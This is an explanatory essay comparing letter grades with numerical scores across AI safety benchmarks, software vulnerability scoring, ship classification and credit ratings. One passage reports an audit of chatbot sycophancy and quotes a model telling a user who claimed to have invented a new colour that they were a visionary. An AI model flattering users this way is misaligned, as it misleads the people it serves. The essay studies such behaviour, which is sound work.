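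Blackwell's result applies to a single reader who understands the score and whose choice doesn't affect what the rater publishes. A buyer who mistakes 3.2% for the share of ordinary customers at risk might choose better with a grade. Measurement error alone doesn't make a grade more useful than the score, provided the reader knows how large the error is. In some economic models, coarse grades inform readers more because the rater has a reason to slant its reports.

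### When the grade measures something else

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, seems at first to show a much larger loss from pass/fail ratings. It examined sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Eight versions of Gemini gave 8,830 responses to 350 prompts designed to invite flattery or agreement, with and without instructions to resist. Gemini was also the judge, scoring each response from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal. Keough used a single cut-off to turn the refusal score into a refuse-or-comply verdict.

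The verdict explained 29% of the variance in the sycophancy scores. About 94% of the responses with a middling sycophancy score of 3 passed. One response passed despite getting the worst possible sycophancy score. In it, the model told a user who claimed to have invented a new colour that the invention was a breakthrough and the user was a visionary.

The pass/fail verdict leaves 71% of the variance in sycophancy unexplained, but Keough attributes only about 5 of those 71 percentage points to the cut-off. The rest reflects the difference between refusing and not flattering, because the verdict is based on the refusal score. Keough found that even the full refusal score, used in the best possible way, explains no more than 35% of the variance in sycophancy. Keough's published distribution implies that a single cut-off at 2 on the sycophancy score itself would have retained more than 80% of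 the variance.

The judges' written reasons support this reading. Keough had three more AI models score a sample of 1,200 responses. In between a quarter and a third of the votes, the judges noted that the prompt hadn't asked for anything harmful. In those cases there was no harmful request to refuse, so the verdict had nothing to measure. For the three added judges, too, most of the unexplained variance remained when Keough used the whole refusal score instead of the verdict.

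It is less clear how far the result extends beyond these judges. Keough tested eight versions from only one family of models, and one of those versions was also the main judge. Because the same prompts recur throughout, Keough estimates that the 8,830 responses provide about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. The judges also almost never gave a sycophancy score of 2 or 4, so that score is coarser than it looks.

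For the human check, five people, including Keough and three relatives, rated 73 of the responses. Their scores for sycophancy and refusal had a correlation of 0.71, while the main judge's scores for the same responses had a correlation of 0.07. The people treated refusing and not flattering as nearly the same thing. Keough replies that all four AI judges kept the two apart. That makes a quirk of one judge unlikely, but it doesn't show that ordinary readers would draw the same distinction.

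### Averaging before grading

Combining several qualities into one score loses information even before the score is converted to a grade. Suppose a rater averages *m* qualities, each with a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average is *A* = [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]/*m*, and its covariance with any one quality is also *A*. The average can therefore explain a share of each quality's variance equal to their squared correlation, *A*²/*A* = *A*.

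The three scores in Keough's audit have pairwise correlations of 0.32, 0.36 and 0.40, which average 0.36. If every pair had that average correlation, a composite of the three would explain (1 + 2 × 0.36)/3, or 57%, of the variance in each quality. If the scores were also normally distributed, and the rater divided the composite into five grades at the cutoffs that preserve the most variance, the grades would keep 92% of that 57%, or 53%. Averaging would therefore lose 43% of the variance in each quality, and grading would lose only about 5 percentage points more.

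The AI Safety Index averages six domains. If each pair of domains had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the overall score would explain 58% of the variance in any one domain. If the domains were unrelated, it would explain 17%. Publishing the overall score as 2.28 instead of C wouldn't recover any of the information lost in averaging. Publishing a separate grade for each domain would preserve much more, because five well-placed grades would retain 92% of a domain's variance under the same assumptions.

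## How many grades the measurements can support

The number of grades a rating can support depends on how large its measurement error is compared with the real differences between products. If the last digit of a score is noise, a grade that drops it loses nothing useful. The calculations so far have ignored this error and treated scores as exact. In AI safety ratings, the error comes mostly from the choice of prompts and the software that judges the answers. Where experts set the grades, it comes from their disagreements.

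### Sampling error

A tester can try only a small sample of the prompts that people might write. If a system answers a share *p* of all such prompts unsafely, and the tester draws *n* of them at random, the standard error of the measured rate is

SE = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

and about 95% of tests will land within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. Heron gave 320 unsafe answers to 10,000 prompts, so its standard error is 0.18 percentage points and its 95% interval runs from 2.9% to 3.5%. The test can't tell Heron from a chatbot at 3.3%. The error shrinks only with the square root of *n*, so a margin of 0.05 points, which would make the decimal place trustworthy, would take about 476,000 prompts.

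AILuminate's official test has 1,000 prompts for each of its 12 hazards. Suppose a system and the reference both have a true rate of 1%, so that Good covers measured rates between 0.5% and 1.5%. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% range is roughly 0.4% to 1.6%, which spans parts of Very Good, Good and Fair. With all 12,000 prompts, the range is 0.8% to 1.2%, well inside Good, so the overall grade is much more reliable than the hazard grades. In this example, each hazard grade has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so a system that matched the reference on all 12 hazards would get nearly two wrong grades on average.

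MLCommons also has to measure the reference's rate, and these figures leave out the error in that measurement. If the two errors were independent, the measured ratio on 1,000 prompts could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.4. In practice both systems answer the same prompts, and some of the error cancels when both fail on the same hard ones.

Rates near zero need a different calculation, because a good system may give no unsafe answers. If its true rate were 0.1%, the chance of *n* prompts without a failure would be 0.999^*n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 2,995. So it takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a figure of 299 prompts for a rate below 1%.

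AILuminate's hazard grades can't meet this standard. A perfect record on 1,000 prompts shows only that the rate of unsafe answers is probably below 0.3%. The grading rule allows one unsafe answer in 1,000 for an Excellent, so a system with a true rate of 0.3% would earn that grade about 20% of the time. The overall grade can do better because it uses 12,000 prompts. Six or fewer unsafe answers would show a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, although the rule allows 12.

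For much rarer harms, Kaur thinks testers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure would only double the odds that a model's failure rate was 0.0007% rather than 0.0014%. A well-chosen attack can provide far more evidence. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attack breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If ordinary prompts elicit harm from the unsafe model once in 1,000 tries and from the safe one once in 2,000, a single failed attack provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that elicit no harm.

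All of this assumes that the prompts are independent. MLCommons let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of others, and a system that fails on one variant will often fail on the rest. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software tool for comparing AI test results, standard errors that allow for dependence between test items can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. If AILuminate's standard errors were three times as large, its 12,000 prompts would give only as much precision as about 1,300 independent ones, and the overall grade would be almost as uncertain as a hazard grade.

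A rater could avoid some of this uncertainty by rating models only on their accuracy on the test's own questions. In *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US standards institute NIST distinguishes this from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population need wider intervals, and NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly on the test questions but not on the wider population. A buyer needs the estimate for the wider population because its customers will ask questions that aren't on the test.

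Chatbots also answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, for one small Llama model, the verdict on a single answer differed from the majority verdict on 20 answers for 7.5% of prompts. These differences matter less for an overall rate, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a Qwen model's unsafe-response rate was 7.50% with five answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150. But the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. A developer who wants to find and fix dangerous prompts therefore needs many more answers per prompt than a rater who wants only the average.

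### Errors in judging the answers

The judging software is AILuminate's largest known source of error. Ghosh and colleagues calculated the benchmark's error band only from the software's rates of false "safe" and false "unsafe" verdicts. The band can span several grades and is widest for the least safe systems.

MLCommons tells users that the benchmark has enough prompts to limit the effect of false judgements. That is true of random mistakes, but not of a judge that leans one way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula for the bias. Let *θ* be the true unsafe rate, *a* the share of safe answers that the judge flags as unsafe, and *b* the share of unsafe answers that it misses. The measured rate will then average

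*θ*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *θ*)*a*

This formula does not include the number of prompts. With hypothetical error rates of *a* = 2% and *b* = 5%, a true rate of 1% would be measured as about 2.93%, and adding prompts would only bring the measurement closer to 2.93%.

Ghosh and colleagues reply that the same judge also inflates the reference's score, which they think greatly reduces the effect on grades. This holds for systems close to the reference, but the false alarms pull every other system's ratio towards 1. The table uses the same invented error rates and a reference with a true rate of 1%.

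| True unsafe rate | Grade from a perfect judge | Measured rate | Ratio to reference | Published grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Excellent | 2.00% | 0.68 | Good |
| 0.4% | Very Good | 2.37% | 0.81 | Good |
| 1% | Good | 2.93% | 1.00 | Good |
| 2% | Fair | 3.86% | 1.32 | Good |
| 3% | Poor | 4.79% | 1.63 | Fair |

A faultless system and one twice as bad as the reference would both be graded Good. A lower false-alarm rate would spread the grades out more, but a system would be likely to get an Excellent only if the judge wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of its safe answers.

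A rater that knows the judge's error rates can correct the bias by calculating (measured rate − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*). People must label a sample of answers to estimate those rates, which adds its own error. Suppose people checked 1,000 safe answers and found that the judge had flagged 20. The corrected rate of 1% would then have a margin of error of about 0.9 points, however many prompts the test had. The rater would gain more here from extra human labels than from extra prompts.

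The correction can also make results worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that corrected estimates can degrade sharply as the judge gets less accurate. If the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on different models, applying one correction to all of them can put two models in the wrong order.

The wording of the judge's instructions can also change a model's score. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had one AI model judge them under 12 sets of instructions that all used the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording. DeepSeek almost always ranked as the least safe model and MiniMax M2 as the safest, but models in the middle often swapped places. Zhang had no human labels,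 so the experiment doesn't show which wording was most accurate.

We can also use Zhang's figures to test whether grading against a reference cancels the judge's strictness. GPT-4.1 had the steadiest rate of the six, between 3.2% and 5.2%. If Kimi K2.5 were the reference under AILuminate's rule, GPT-4.1 would be graded Good under five of the twelve wordings and Very Good under the other seven, mostly because Kimi's rate varied between 3.9% and 17.7%. In this case, a relative grade would be less stable than the score.

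*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) therefore recommends that testers publish the judge's error rates, including how often it catches unsafe answers and how often it flags safe ones. MLCommons could do this without revealing how its judge works.

### Disagreement among reviewers

The AI Safety Index's seven reviewers are a small sample of the experts who could have graded the companies. Because the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, outsiders can only roughly guess the standard error. Suppose five reviewers grade each domain, and their grades for one company have a standard deviation of 0.5 grade points, which is between one and two steps on the letter scale. The domain average then has a standard error of 0.5/√5, or about 0.22.

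How much the Institute reduces error by averaging six domains depends on why reviewers disagree. If their errors are independent across domains, the overall score has a 95% margin of about 0.18. If a reviewer who distrusts a company marks it down equally in all six, averaging doesn't reduce that error, and the margin is 0.44. OpenAI lost its C+ over a fall of 0.03, which is much smaller than either margin. Some of the error would cancel in that comparison, though, because the panel was mostly the same in both editions. The Institute could settle how large the margin is by publishing the spread of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

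### Counting the levels a test can separate

Psychometricians, who design and study tests of people, have a formula for how many levels a test can separate. *Reliability, Separation, Strata Statistics* defines *G* as the standard deviation of the true scores divided by the typical measurement error. Nearly all true scores lie within two standard deviations of the mean, a range of 4*G* errors, and the formula adds one more error because measured scores spread more widely than true ones. Two scores need to be about 2.8 errors apart (1.96 × √2) before the difference is statistically significant, which the formula rounds up to 3. The number of levels is therefore

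(4*G* + 1)/3

Testers usually report reliability, the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences. It equals *G*²/(1 + *G*²), so *G* is the square root of reliability/(1 − reliability). The last column below shows how often a second, equally reliable test would change a product's grade, assuming normally distributed scores and the five-grade scale that retains the most variance.

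| Reliability | *G* | Levels | Grade changes on a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 3.0 | about 50% |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 4.3 | about 39% |
| 0.95 | 4.4 | 6.1 | about 28% |

Five grades need a reliability of about 0.92 by this formula. *Reliability and Separation* uses a stricter count, with *G* itself as the number of levels, so a reliability of 0.8 supports only two grades and five would need 0.96. *Number of Person or Item Strata* recommends the stricter count when the extreme scores look accidental and the looser one when they reflect truly extreme performance. The looser count seems to suit AI cheating rates that range from 0.8% to 62.8%.

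Reliability also depends on which products the rater tests. If all the chatbots improved until their true rates were similar, the same test would support fewer grades.

Recent work on AI rankings shows that some tests support finer distinctions between models than others. *TraceDance* (2026) scored nine models on 107 sets of tasks for AI agents and published their pass rates to one decimal place. But when it redrew the 107 sets at random 5,000 times, it could separate the models into only three groups. Claude Opus 4.8 was alone at the top with 33.5%, four models between 27.2% and 29.3% formed the second group, and the other four formed the third. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) could determine every model's rank on MMLU-Pro, a large test of academic knowledge, although some ranks remained uncertain on three other tests.

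*TraceDance* also shows why checking whether intervals overlap is a poor way to compare models. The intervals for the top two models, 28.7% to 38.2% and 24.8% to 34.0%, overlap a good deal. But the gap between the models is 4.2 points, with an interval of 1.7 to 6.6 that excludes zero. The gap can be estimated this precisely because both models attempted the same tasks and did poorly on many of the same ones.

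### Whether grades cure false precision

Supporters of grades often argue that the tests aren't precise enough to justify a decimal place. A grade does hide small errors when the score is far from a cut-off. With AILuminate's reference at 4%, a chatbot whose true rate is also 4% would score between about 3.6% and 4.4% on 10,000 prompts and would practically always be graded Good.

A chatbot with a true rate of 5.8% would be graded Good about 80% of the time and Fair about 20% of the time, so two identical tests would give it different grades nearly a third of the time. The standard error of its score is less than a quarter of a percentage point, but a buyer who sees only the two grades would take them for the difference between a class centred on 4% and one centred on 9%.

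The table shows that even with a reliability of 0.95, when the formula supports six levels, more than a quarter of products would change grade on a retest if the scale had five grades. The formula counts the levels whose centres the test can tell apart, but many products are not near a centre. Using fewer grades reduces the number of changes but makes each one more serious. With a single cut-off at the mean and a reliability of 0.9, 14% of products would switch between pass and fail.

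An interval deals with the problem more directly. From "3.2% (2.9% to 3.5%)", a reader can tell that Heron is effectively tied with a chatbot at 3.3% and safely below 6%, neither of which is clear from the grade "Good". In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller urged AI testers to report intervals and noted that most question-and-answer tests lacked them. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same criticism of rankings, which testers typically publish as single values.

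But an interval covers only the errors the rater included in the calculation. In Zhang's experiment, the sampling interval around DeepSeek's lowest rate, 13.3%, would run from about 10% to 17%, yet another wording gave 37.5% for the same answers. Readers might wrongly trust such an interval more than the 13.3% alone. Zhang suggests reporting the range of results across several wordings, which would be much wider.

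### The dispute over software vulnerability scores

A similar argument in software security concerns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. In the versions most in dispute, an assessor answers multiple-choice questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, and a formula turns the answers into a "base score". Small differences in score can have large consequences. For example, a payment card industry rule adopted in 2007 required merchants to show that none of their systems had a flaw that scored 4.0 or more.

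The decimals in CVSS scores partly reflect the design of the formula. Scores under the first version tended to cluster in a few places, so CVSS-SIG, the group that maintains the system, worked on the formulas to spread them out. Spreading out the scores makes the scale look finer without adding any information about the flaws.

The best-known critics of CVSS work at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which houses the security centre CERT/CC. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports their complaint that too many organizations treat the base score as the risk a flaw poses to them. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) proposes an alternative called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An organization answers questions in a decision tree, such as whether attackers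 are already exploiting the flaw, and arrives at one of four actions: defer the fix, schedule it, do it sooner than scheduled, or do it immediately. CERT/CC wants both the inputs and the outputs to be qualitative, with no unjustified conversion to numbers in between.

CVSS's defenders say the base score was only meant to measure severity, so its misuse as a measure of risk is not a fault in the scale. They also have evidence that the formula isn't arbitrary. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, compared the formula's scores with the judgement of the experts who maintain CVSS. The two differed by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most, and the acceptable deviation was 0.20. Spring was also the lead author of the SSVC proposal.

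That study shows that the formula reproduces the experts' opinions, but not that different assessors will answer the questions the same way. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) retested 59 assessors after nine months, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings to flaws they had rated before. This is strong evidence against trusting the decimal place. It is weaker evidence in favor of SSVC, because SSVC also depends on people's answers to multiple-choice questions. Jeff Williams of Contrast Security told CyberScoop that every such system rests on factors that someone has to estimate. In SSVC, one wrong estimate can change the decision from "schedule" to "immediately".

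SSVC's advantage is that its classes match the actions an organization can take, so a difference between two ratings always calls for a different response. That helps the people fixing flaws, but someone comparing the severity of flaws across thousands of products may still prefer a number. Most CVSS assessors seem to accept the trade-off. In the 2023 study, 85% found the system inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

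## Ship classification: from graded ships to a single pass line

London underwriters in the 1760s often had to decide whether to insure a ship, and at what premium, without seeing it. University of Oxford's *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping* explains that no single source recorded how well ships had been built and repaired. Underwriters could inspect a ship themselves or rely on second-hand reports. In 1760 a group at Edward Lloyd's coffee house founded the society that became Lloyd's Register, and in 1764 it published a book listing each ship's owner, age, place of building and grade.

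Lloyd's Register graded a ship's hull A, E, I, O or U, and its masts and rigging G, M or B, for good, middling or bad. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Classification symbols 1764-1994* shows that numbers soon replaced the second set of letters, and by 1775 the best ships were rated "A1". The Register never merged the two marks into one grade, so an underwriter could tell a sound hull with poor rigging from a poor hull with sound rigging.

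### The quarrel over age and place of building

In 1797 the Register began to let ships built in London keep the first class for 13 years, but ships built in other British ports for only eight. A ten-year-old ship from Whitby would therefore have a lower grade than an identical ship from the Thames. More than 40% of that year's new ships were built in those other ports.

Underwriters and shipowners both had reason to think that a grade could hide facts about a ship. Underwriters wanted the Register to expose what one contemporary called "deceptions" about a ship's build, age, quality and repairs. They may have relied on the place and date of building because these are harder to disguise than a rotten plank. Shipowners thought the new grades hid the quality of ships built outside London. They also struggled to check the grades, because the underwriters fined subscribers who showed the book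 to outsiders.

In 1799 the owners started their own register, the Red Book, whose preface called the underwriters' new principle "perfectly erroneous". But the owners also ended up grading by age and origin. *The Lloyd's Register Archive* (Wilcox, Phillipson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Red Book gave a new ship the first class for a term that depended on its timber and where it was built, from 12 years for Indian teak down to four for Nova Scotian fir. The owners seem to have objected less to grading by age than to the terms their own ships received.

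An older ship could stay in the Red Book's second class only if a survey confirmed it was free from defects, so the lower grade could rest on better evidence of a ship's condition than the higher one. By 1833, 37% of the ships in the Red Book were in the first class, 61% in the second and 2% in the third, so two ships picked at random would have the same hull grade about half the time.

Grading by age also led owners to build ships they didn't need. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Researching the earliest Register of Ships*, a ship that had outlived its A1 term couldn't regain the grade through repairs, however thorough, so owners built new ships just to have an A1. This wasted scarce timber and created a glut of ships that pushed down freight rates.

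Most ships appeared in both registers, under different rules. Critics complained that standards varied from port to port and that neither society supervised its surveyors properly. By 1833 the underwriters' book had 163 subscribers and the owners' book 75, and both societies were close to bankruptcy.

### The merged society and the end of the middle grades

The two societies merged in 1834 under a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners. The new Lloyd's Register appointed 63 surveyors, barred them from investing in ships they inspected, and often moved them between ports so that they wouldn't grow too close to local builders. It had 721 subscribers in its first year, three times as many as the two old books together. Some of that growth may be due to the lower price, since it charged three guineas a year and the underwriters had charged ten.

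The committee kept letter grades but tied them more closely to a ship's condition. Surveyors inspected new ships at three stages of construction, and an owner could now keep or regain an A by restoring the ship. Merchants could also tell from the grade what a ship could safely carry.

| Grade from 1834 | Suitable cargo and voyages |
|---|---|
| A | Dry and perishable goods, to all parts of the world |
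| Æ | Perishable goods, in a ship past its term for A |
| E | Only goods that seawater wouldn't damage, to all parts of the world |
| I | The same goods as E, on short voyages within Europe |

A merchant shipping sugar needed a ship graded A or Æ, while one shipping coal could use a ship graded E. Each grade matched a decision the merchant had to make, which is the advantage claimed for SSVC in software security.

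The middle grades then emptied. Wilcox and colleagues collected the society's own yearly totals, which cover about 900,000 entries between 1809 and 1881.

| Year | A | Æ | E | Unclassed | A as a share of classed ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1836 | 22% | 23% | 6% | 49% | 43% |
| 1854 | 52% | 28% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 1869 | 60% | 6% | – | 34% | 91% |
| 1881 | 49% | 2% | – | 49% | 96% |

The unclassed column is hard to compare across years because in 1836 it included ships still waiting for their first survey under the new rules, and from 1874 the Register also listed ships that other societies had classed. But Æ had nearly disappeared by 1869, before the 1874 change, and the share of unclassed ships rose as the share of Æ ships fell. Some ships that would once have had a middle grade may therefore have gone unclassed. Wilcox and colleagues leave the causes to further research.

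The table also makes the change look more complete than it was, because "A" covers many variants. From 1870 Lloyd's Register graded iron ships 100A1, 90A1, 85A1 or 80A1, and surveyed the two lower classes more often. By 1900 there were six steps from 75 to 100, which the society said were "for the purpose of comparison only". The 1924 and 1951 registers list only 100A1 and 90A1 for ordinary iron and steel ships, and the 1970 register, about a century after the grading began, lists only 100A1.

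The symbol 100A1 remained in use after the ranking ended. In the 1994 key, "100" means that the ship is suitable for sea-going service, "A" that it meets the society's rules and is in good and efficient condition, and "1" that it carries proper anchoring or mooring equipment. N replaces the 1 on a ship whose work requires no such equipment. Further notations describe features such as strengthening for ice or heavy cargoes. A ship marked A1 without the 100 may be safe in the harbour it was built for, so the 100 should not be read as a safety score.

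### How a ship gets into class and stays there

The designer of a new ship submits plans, and the classification society's engineers check them against its rules for hulls, machinery and essential equipment. Surveyors then inspect the work at the shipyard and attend trials, and the society issues a class certificate if the ship passes. Afterwards the ship needs a survey every year, a closer one about halfway through each five-year period, and a thorough one at the end. A surveyor who finds a defect can set a "condition of class", a repair with a deadline. If the owner misses the deadline, the ship can lose its class.

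The societies collect far more information than they publish. At the thorough surveys, for example, technicians measure how much steel has corroded away. Suppose the rules required owners to replace any plate that had lost 20% of its thickness (an invented limit). Two ships whose worst plates had lost 3% and 19% would both be in class, although the second might cross the limit long before its next measurement.

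IACS members share minimum requirements, which makes the pass line comparable from one member to another. But two surveyors can apply the same rule with different care, so members must also submit their quality systems to outside audits. An insurer can therefore treat class with any member as roughly the same minimum. IACS says its members class more than 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage, so the insurer can't use class to choose among most ships.

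### The Erika and the Prestige

In December 1999 the tanker Erika, built in 1975, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Its owner had moved it the year before from Bureau Veritas to the Italian classification society RINA, an IACS member. French accident investigators blamed poor maintenance and the rapid corrosion it caused. In 2008 a Paris court convicted RINA of renewing the ship's certificate after an inspection that fell below professional standards, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012.

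The Prestige, built in 1976, suffered hull damage in a storm off north-west Spain in November 2002. Spain ordered it away from the coast, and six days later it broke up and sank, spilling more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. The ship was in class with the American Bureau of Shipping, which had surveyed it that May. Spain sued the society, but in 2012 a US appeals court ruled that Spain hadn't produced enough evidence that the society had acted recklessly.

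These cases show that a ship in class can be in terrible condition, but they are weaker evidence against having only one pass line. If RINA had scored the Erika from 0 to 100 after the same inadequate inspection, the score would have been wrong too. The oil company Total had also checked the ship before chartering it, and the French courts found that check negligent too. A finer scale would have helped only if the surveyors had measured the corrosion properly and found it just inside the limit.

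Two sinkings also can't show how often classification fails. Heij and Knapp (2019), in *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents*, count 1,178 serious or very serious incidents in 2017 among about 72,000 ships, or about 1.6 per 100. Judging the pass line would require comparing that rate for ships in and out of class, allowing for age, type and trade.

The European Union kept the pass line and tried to make it more reliable. An owner facing expensive repairs could move a ship to another society hoping for an easier survey, and the new society might not know what the old one had found. A 2001 directive required the old society to give the new one the ship's complete file. The new society could issue certificates only after the owner had completed all overdue surveys and repairs as the old society had specified. In 2009 the EU added fines of up to 5% of a society's relevant turnover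 and required independent assessment of the societies' quality systems. These measures still didn't give charterers a way to tell a barely adequate ship from an excellent one.

### RightShip's stars and scores

Companies that hire ships had already begun to buy finer ratings. RightShip, a vetting company that started in 2001, rated ships from one to five stars according to how likely they were to have an accident. Its chief executive, Warwick Norman, told Maritime Professional in 2016 that a one-star ship had been 20 times more likely than a five-star ship to have an incident in 2015. That would be a very large difference among ships that were mostly in class, but the figure is the company's own. Elder Research, a consultancy that worked for RightShip, confirms in its case study *Validating a Predictive Model of Maritime Casualty Risk for RightShip* that ships with fewer stars had a higher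 chance of incidents, but it gives no rates.

In 2021, RightShip replaced the stars with a Safety Score from 0 to 5, which is closer to a grade despite its name. IBJ's *RightShip launches new safety score* (2020) reports that the stars predicted incidents over the next 12 months, while the new rating would describe operational performance using only factors that operators control. RightShip's *Safety Score Methodology* explains that the company removed a ship's size, type and builder after listening to the industry, and that the model also excludes age. Operators can act on the new rating more easily. But insurers care about a ship's risk whether or not the operator can change it, and Heij and Knapp found that size, age and type all help to predict serious incidents.

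The lower part of RightShip's scale is a series of pass lines. A sanctioned ship gets 0, and a ship that breaks certain rules gets 1 or 2 until its manager resolves the problem. A statistical model gives the remaining ships 3, 4 or 5 based on six sub-scores. According to RightShip's *Safety Score 3, 4 and 5*, past incidents and the record of the company managing the ship count most, while the ship's flag and classification society count least. Every ship in class with an IACS member gets 5 out of 5 for class, and a ship outside IACS can't get more than 2 overall. Class is therefore still a pass line within the finer rating and doesn't contribute to the differences between 3, 4 and 5.

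Like AILuminate's grades, the Safety Score is relative, so it is hard to compare over time. RightShip recalculates the cut-offs every month to keep roughly the same proportion of ships at each level. RightShip's *Safety Score model retrain* acknowledges that a ship's rating can change because of where it stands relative to other ships. RightShip also gives a 3, as an average, to a ship that no port inspector has visited in five years, so a 3 can mean that the ship's safety is unknown.

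RightShip advises charterers to treat the Safety Score as a first indication and then request a full vetting, which gives the final verdict on one ship, one cargo and one voyage. After the vetting, RightShip may recommend a ship with any rating from 1 to 5.

### Port inspections and what they predict

Governments inspect foreign ships in their ports and can detain those with serious defects. The Paris Memorandum, under which European countries and Canada coordinate these inspections, has long used the results to put flag states on a white, grey or black list. Its standard method takes a detention rate of 7% as the benchmark. For a flag with *N* inspections over three years, the two cut-offs are

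0.07*N* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √[*N* × 0.07 × 0.93])

With 100 inspections, a flag goes on the white list if it has at most two detentions and on the black list if it has at least 12. With 1,000 inspections, the cut-offs are 56 and 84. The grey list covers detention rates from 3% to 11% at 100 inspections but only from 5.7% to 8.3% at 1,000. Unlike AILuminate's grades, these classes allow for sampling error, because a flag stays grey until inspections give fairly strong evidence that it is better or worse than the benchmark. The Memorandum rates classification societies in a similar way, using detentions for which it holds the society responsible.

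A detention rate is useful to a charterer worried about delays, but it may be a poor guide to accidents. Heij and Knapp built statistical models from inspections and incidents between 2010 and 2014, then tested them on the first three months of 2018. The correlation between a ship's risk of detention and its risk of a serious incident was very low. Past detentions predicted further detentions, but they did not improve predictions of serious incidents once the models included a ship's other characteristics and its incident history. Older and smaller ships were more likely to be detained, while newer and larger ships were more likely to have a serious incident.

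Detentions may still be useful. If an owner repairs a dangerous ship after inspectors detain it, the ship may avoid the accident that would have linked its detention and accident records. But Heij and Knapp also found that inspectors who considered incident risk as well as detention risk would pick out 30–50% more of the ships that went on to have serious incidents. The Paris Memorandum's ship profiles, which sort ships into high, standard and low risk, use past detentions but not past accidents. Adding accident records would improve safety more than adding risk levels. Shipping has meanwhile returned to letter grades for carbon intensity, with the International Maritime Organization now having ships graded from A to E.

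## Credit ratings: finer steps, and whether one letter means one risk

While ship classification moved from several grades towards one pass line, credit ratings became finer. In 1909 the American publisher John Moody sorted most listed railroad bonds into letter grades. No regulator used the grades, and they largely reflected public information. *The Value of Ratings* finds that when Moody graded a bond lower than its price had implied, the price fell and the yield, which is the annual return to someone who buys at the current price, rose. Bonds that Moody rated also became cheaper to trade, because the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. The coarse letter grades changed what investors would pay even though yields already gave them a finer, numerical measure of risk.

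Moody's scale now runs from Aaa through Aa, A, Baa, Ba, B, Caa and Ca to C. S&P's equivalent grades are AAA, AA, A, BBB and so on. Both agencies split most grades into three notches, which makes 21 notches in all. Moody's marks them with a 1, 2 or 3, and S&P uses a plus, no sign or a minus. Bonds rated Baa3 or BBB− and above are "investment grade", which many rules use as a cutoff.

A letter rating ranks a borrower's credit risk relative to that of other borrowers. Agencies expect A bonds to default less often than BBB bonds, but none of the three largest agencies (Moody's, S&P and Fitch) defines A by a target default rate. Both groups may default more often in a recession, and the ratings are still right if A bonds default less often than BBB bonds.

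The agencies also rank by slightly different things. S&P's letters concern the likelihood of default. Moody's global scale concerns expected loss, which is that likelihood multiplied by the share of their money lenders would lose in a default. Suppose company X has a 1% chance of default and its lenders would lose 60%, while company Y has a 2% chance and its lenders would lose 20%. The expected loss is 0.6% for X and 0.4% for Y. S&P should rank X higher and Moody's should rank Y higher, without either making a mistake.

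### What the extra notches added in 1982

Until 1982 Moody's used whole letters, so investors couldn't tell from an A whether a company was nearly an Aa or nearly a Baa. That April it added the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to the letters from Aa to B. This gave researchers an unusual chance to separate the effect of a rating from the effect of news about the borrower, which is hard to do because agencies normally change a rating when something has happened to the borrower. Mora and Aintablian (2006), in *A Fabricated Ceiling?*, knew of only one study of a change that was purely about the ratings themselves.

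That study is Kliger and Sarig's *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (2000). Moody's had refined all its ratings at once, without advance notice and without any change in the borrowers' risks. So Kliger and Sarig looked at how prices moved when a company's new rating was better or worse than investors would have expected. If investors had thought a company was a typical A, an A1 would be good news and an A3 bad news.

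After good news, the company's bonds rose in value and its shares fell, and after bad news the reverse happened. The total value of the company didn't change. A simple example shows why shareholders can lose when a company turns out to be safer. Suppose a company owes its bondholders $100 million next year, without interest. If its assets will be worth either $90 million or $110 million, with equal chances, the bondholders will get $95 million on average and the shareholders $5 million. If the assets will instead be worth either $60 million or $140 million, again with equal chances, the bondholders will get $80 million on average and the shareholders $20 million, so the company is worth $100 million in both cases. Investors who learn from an A1 that the company is the steadier kind should pay more for its bonds and less for its shares.

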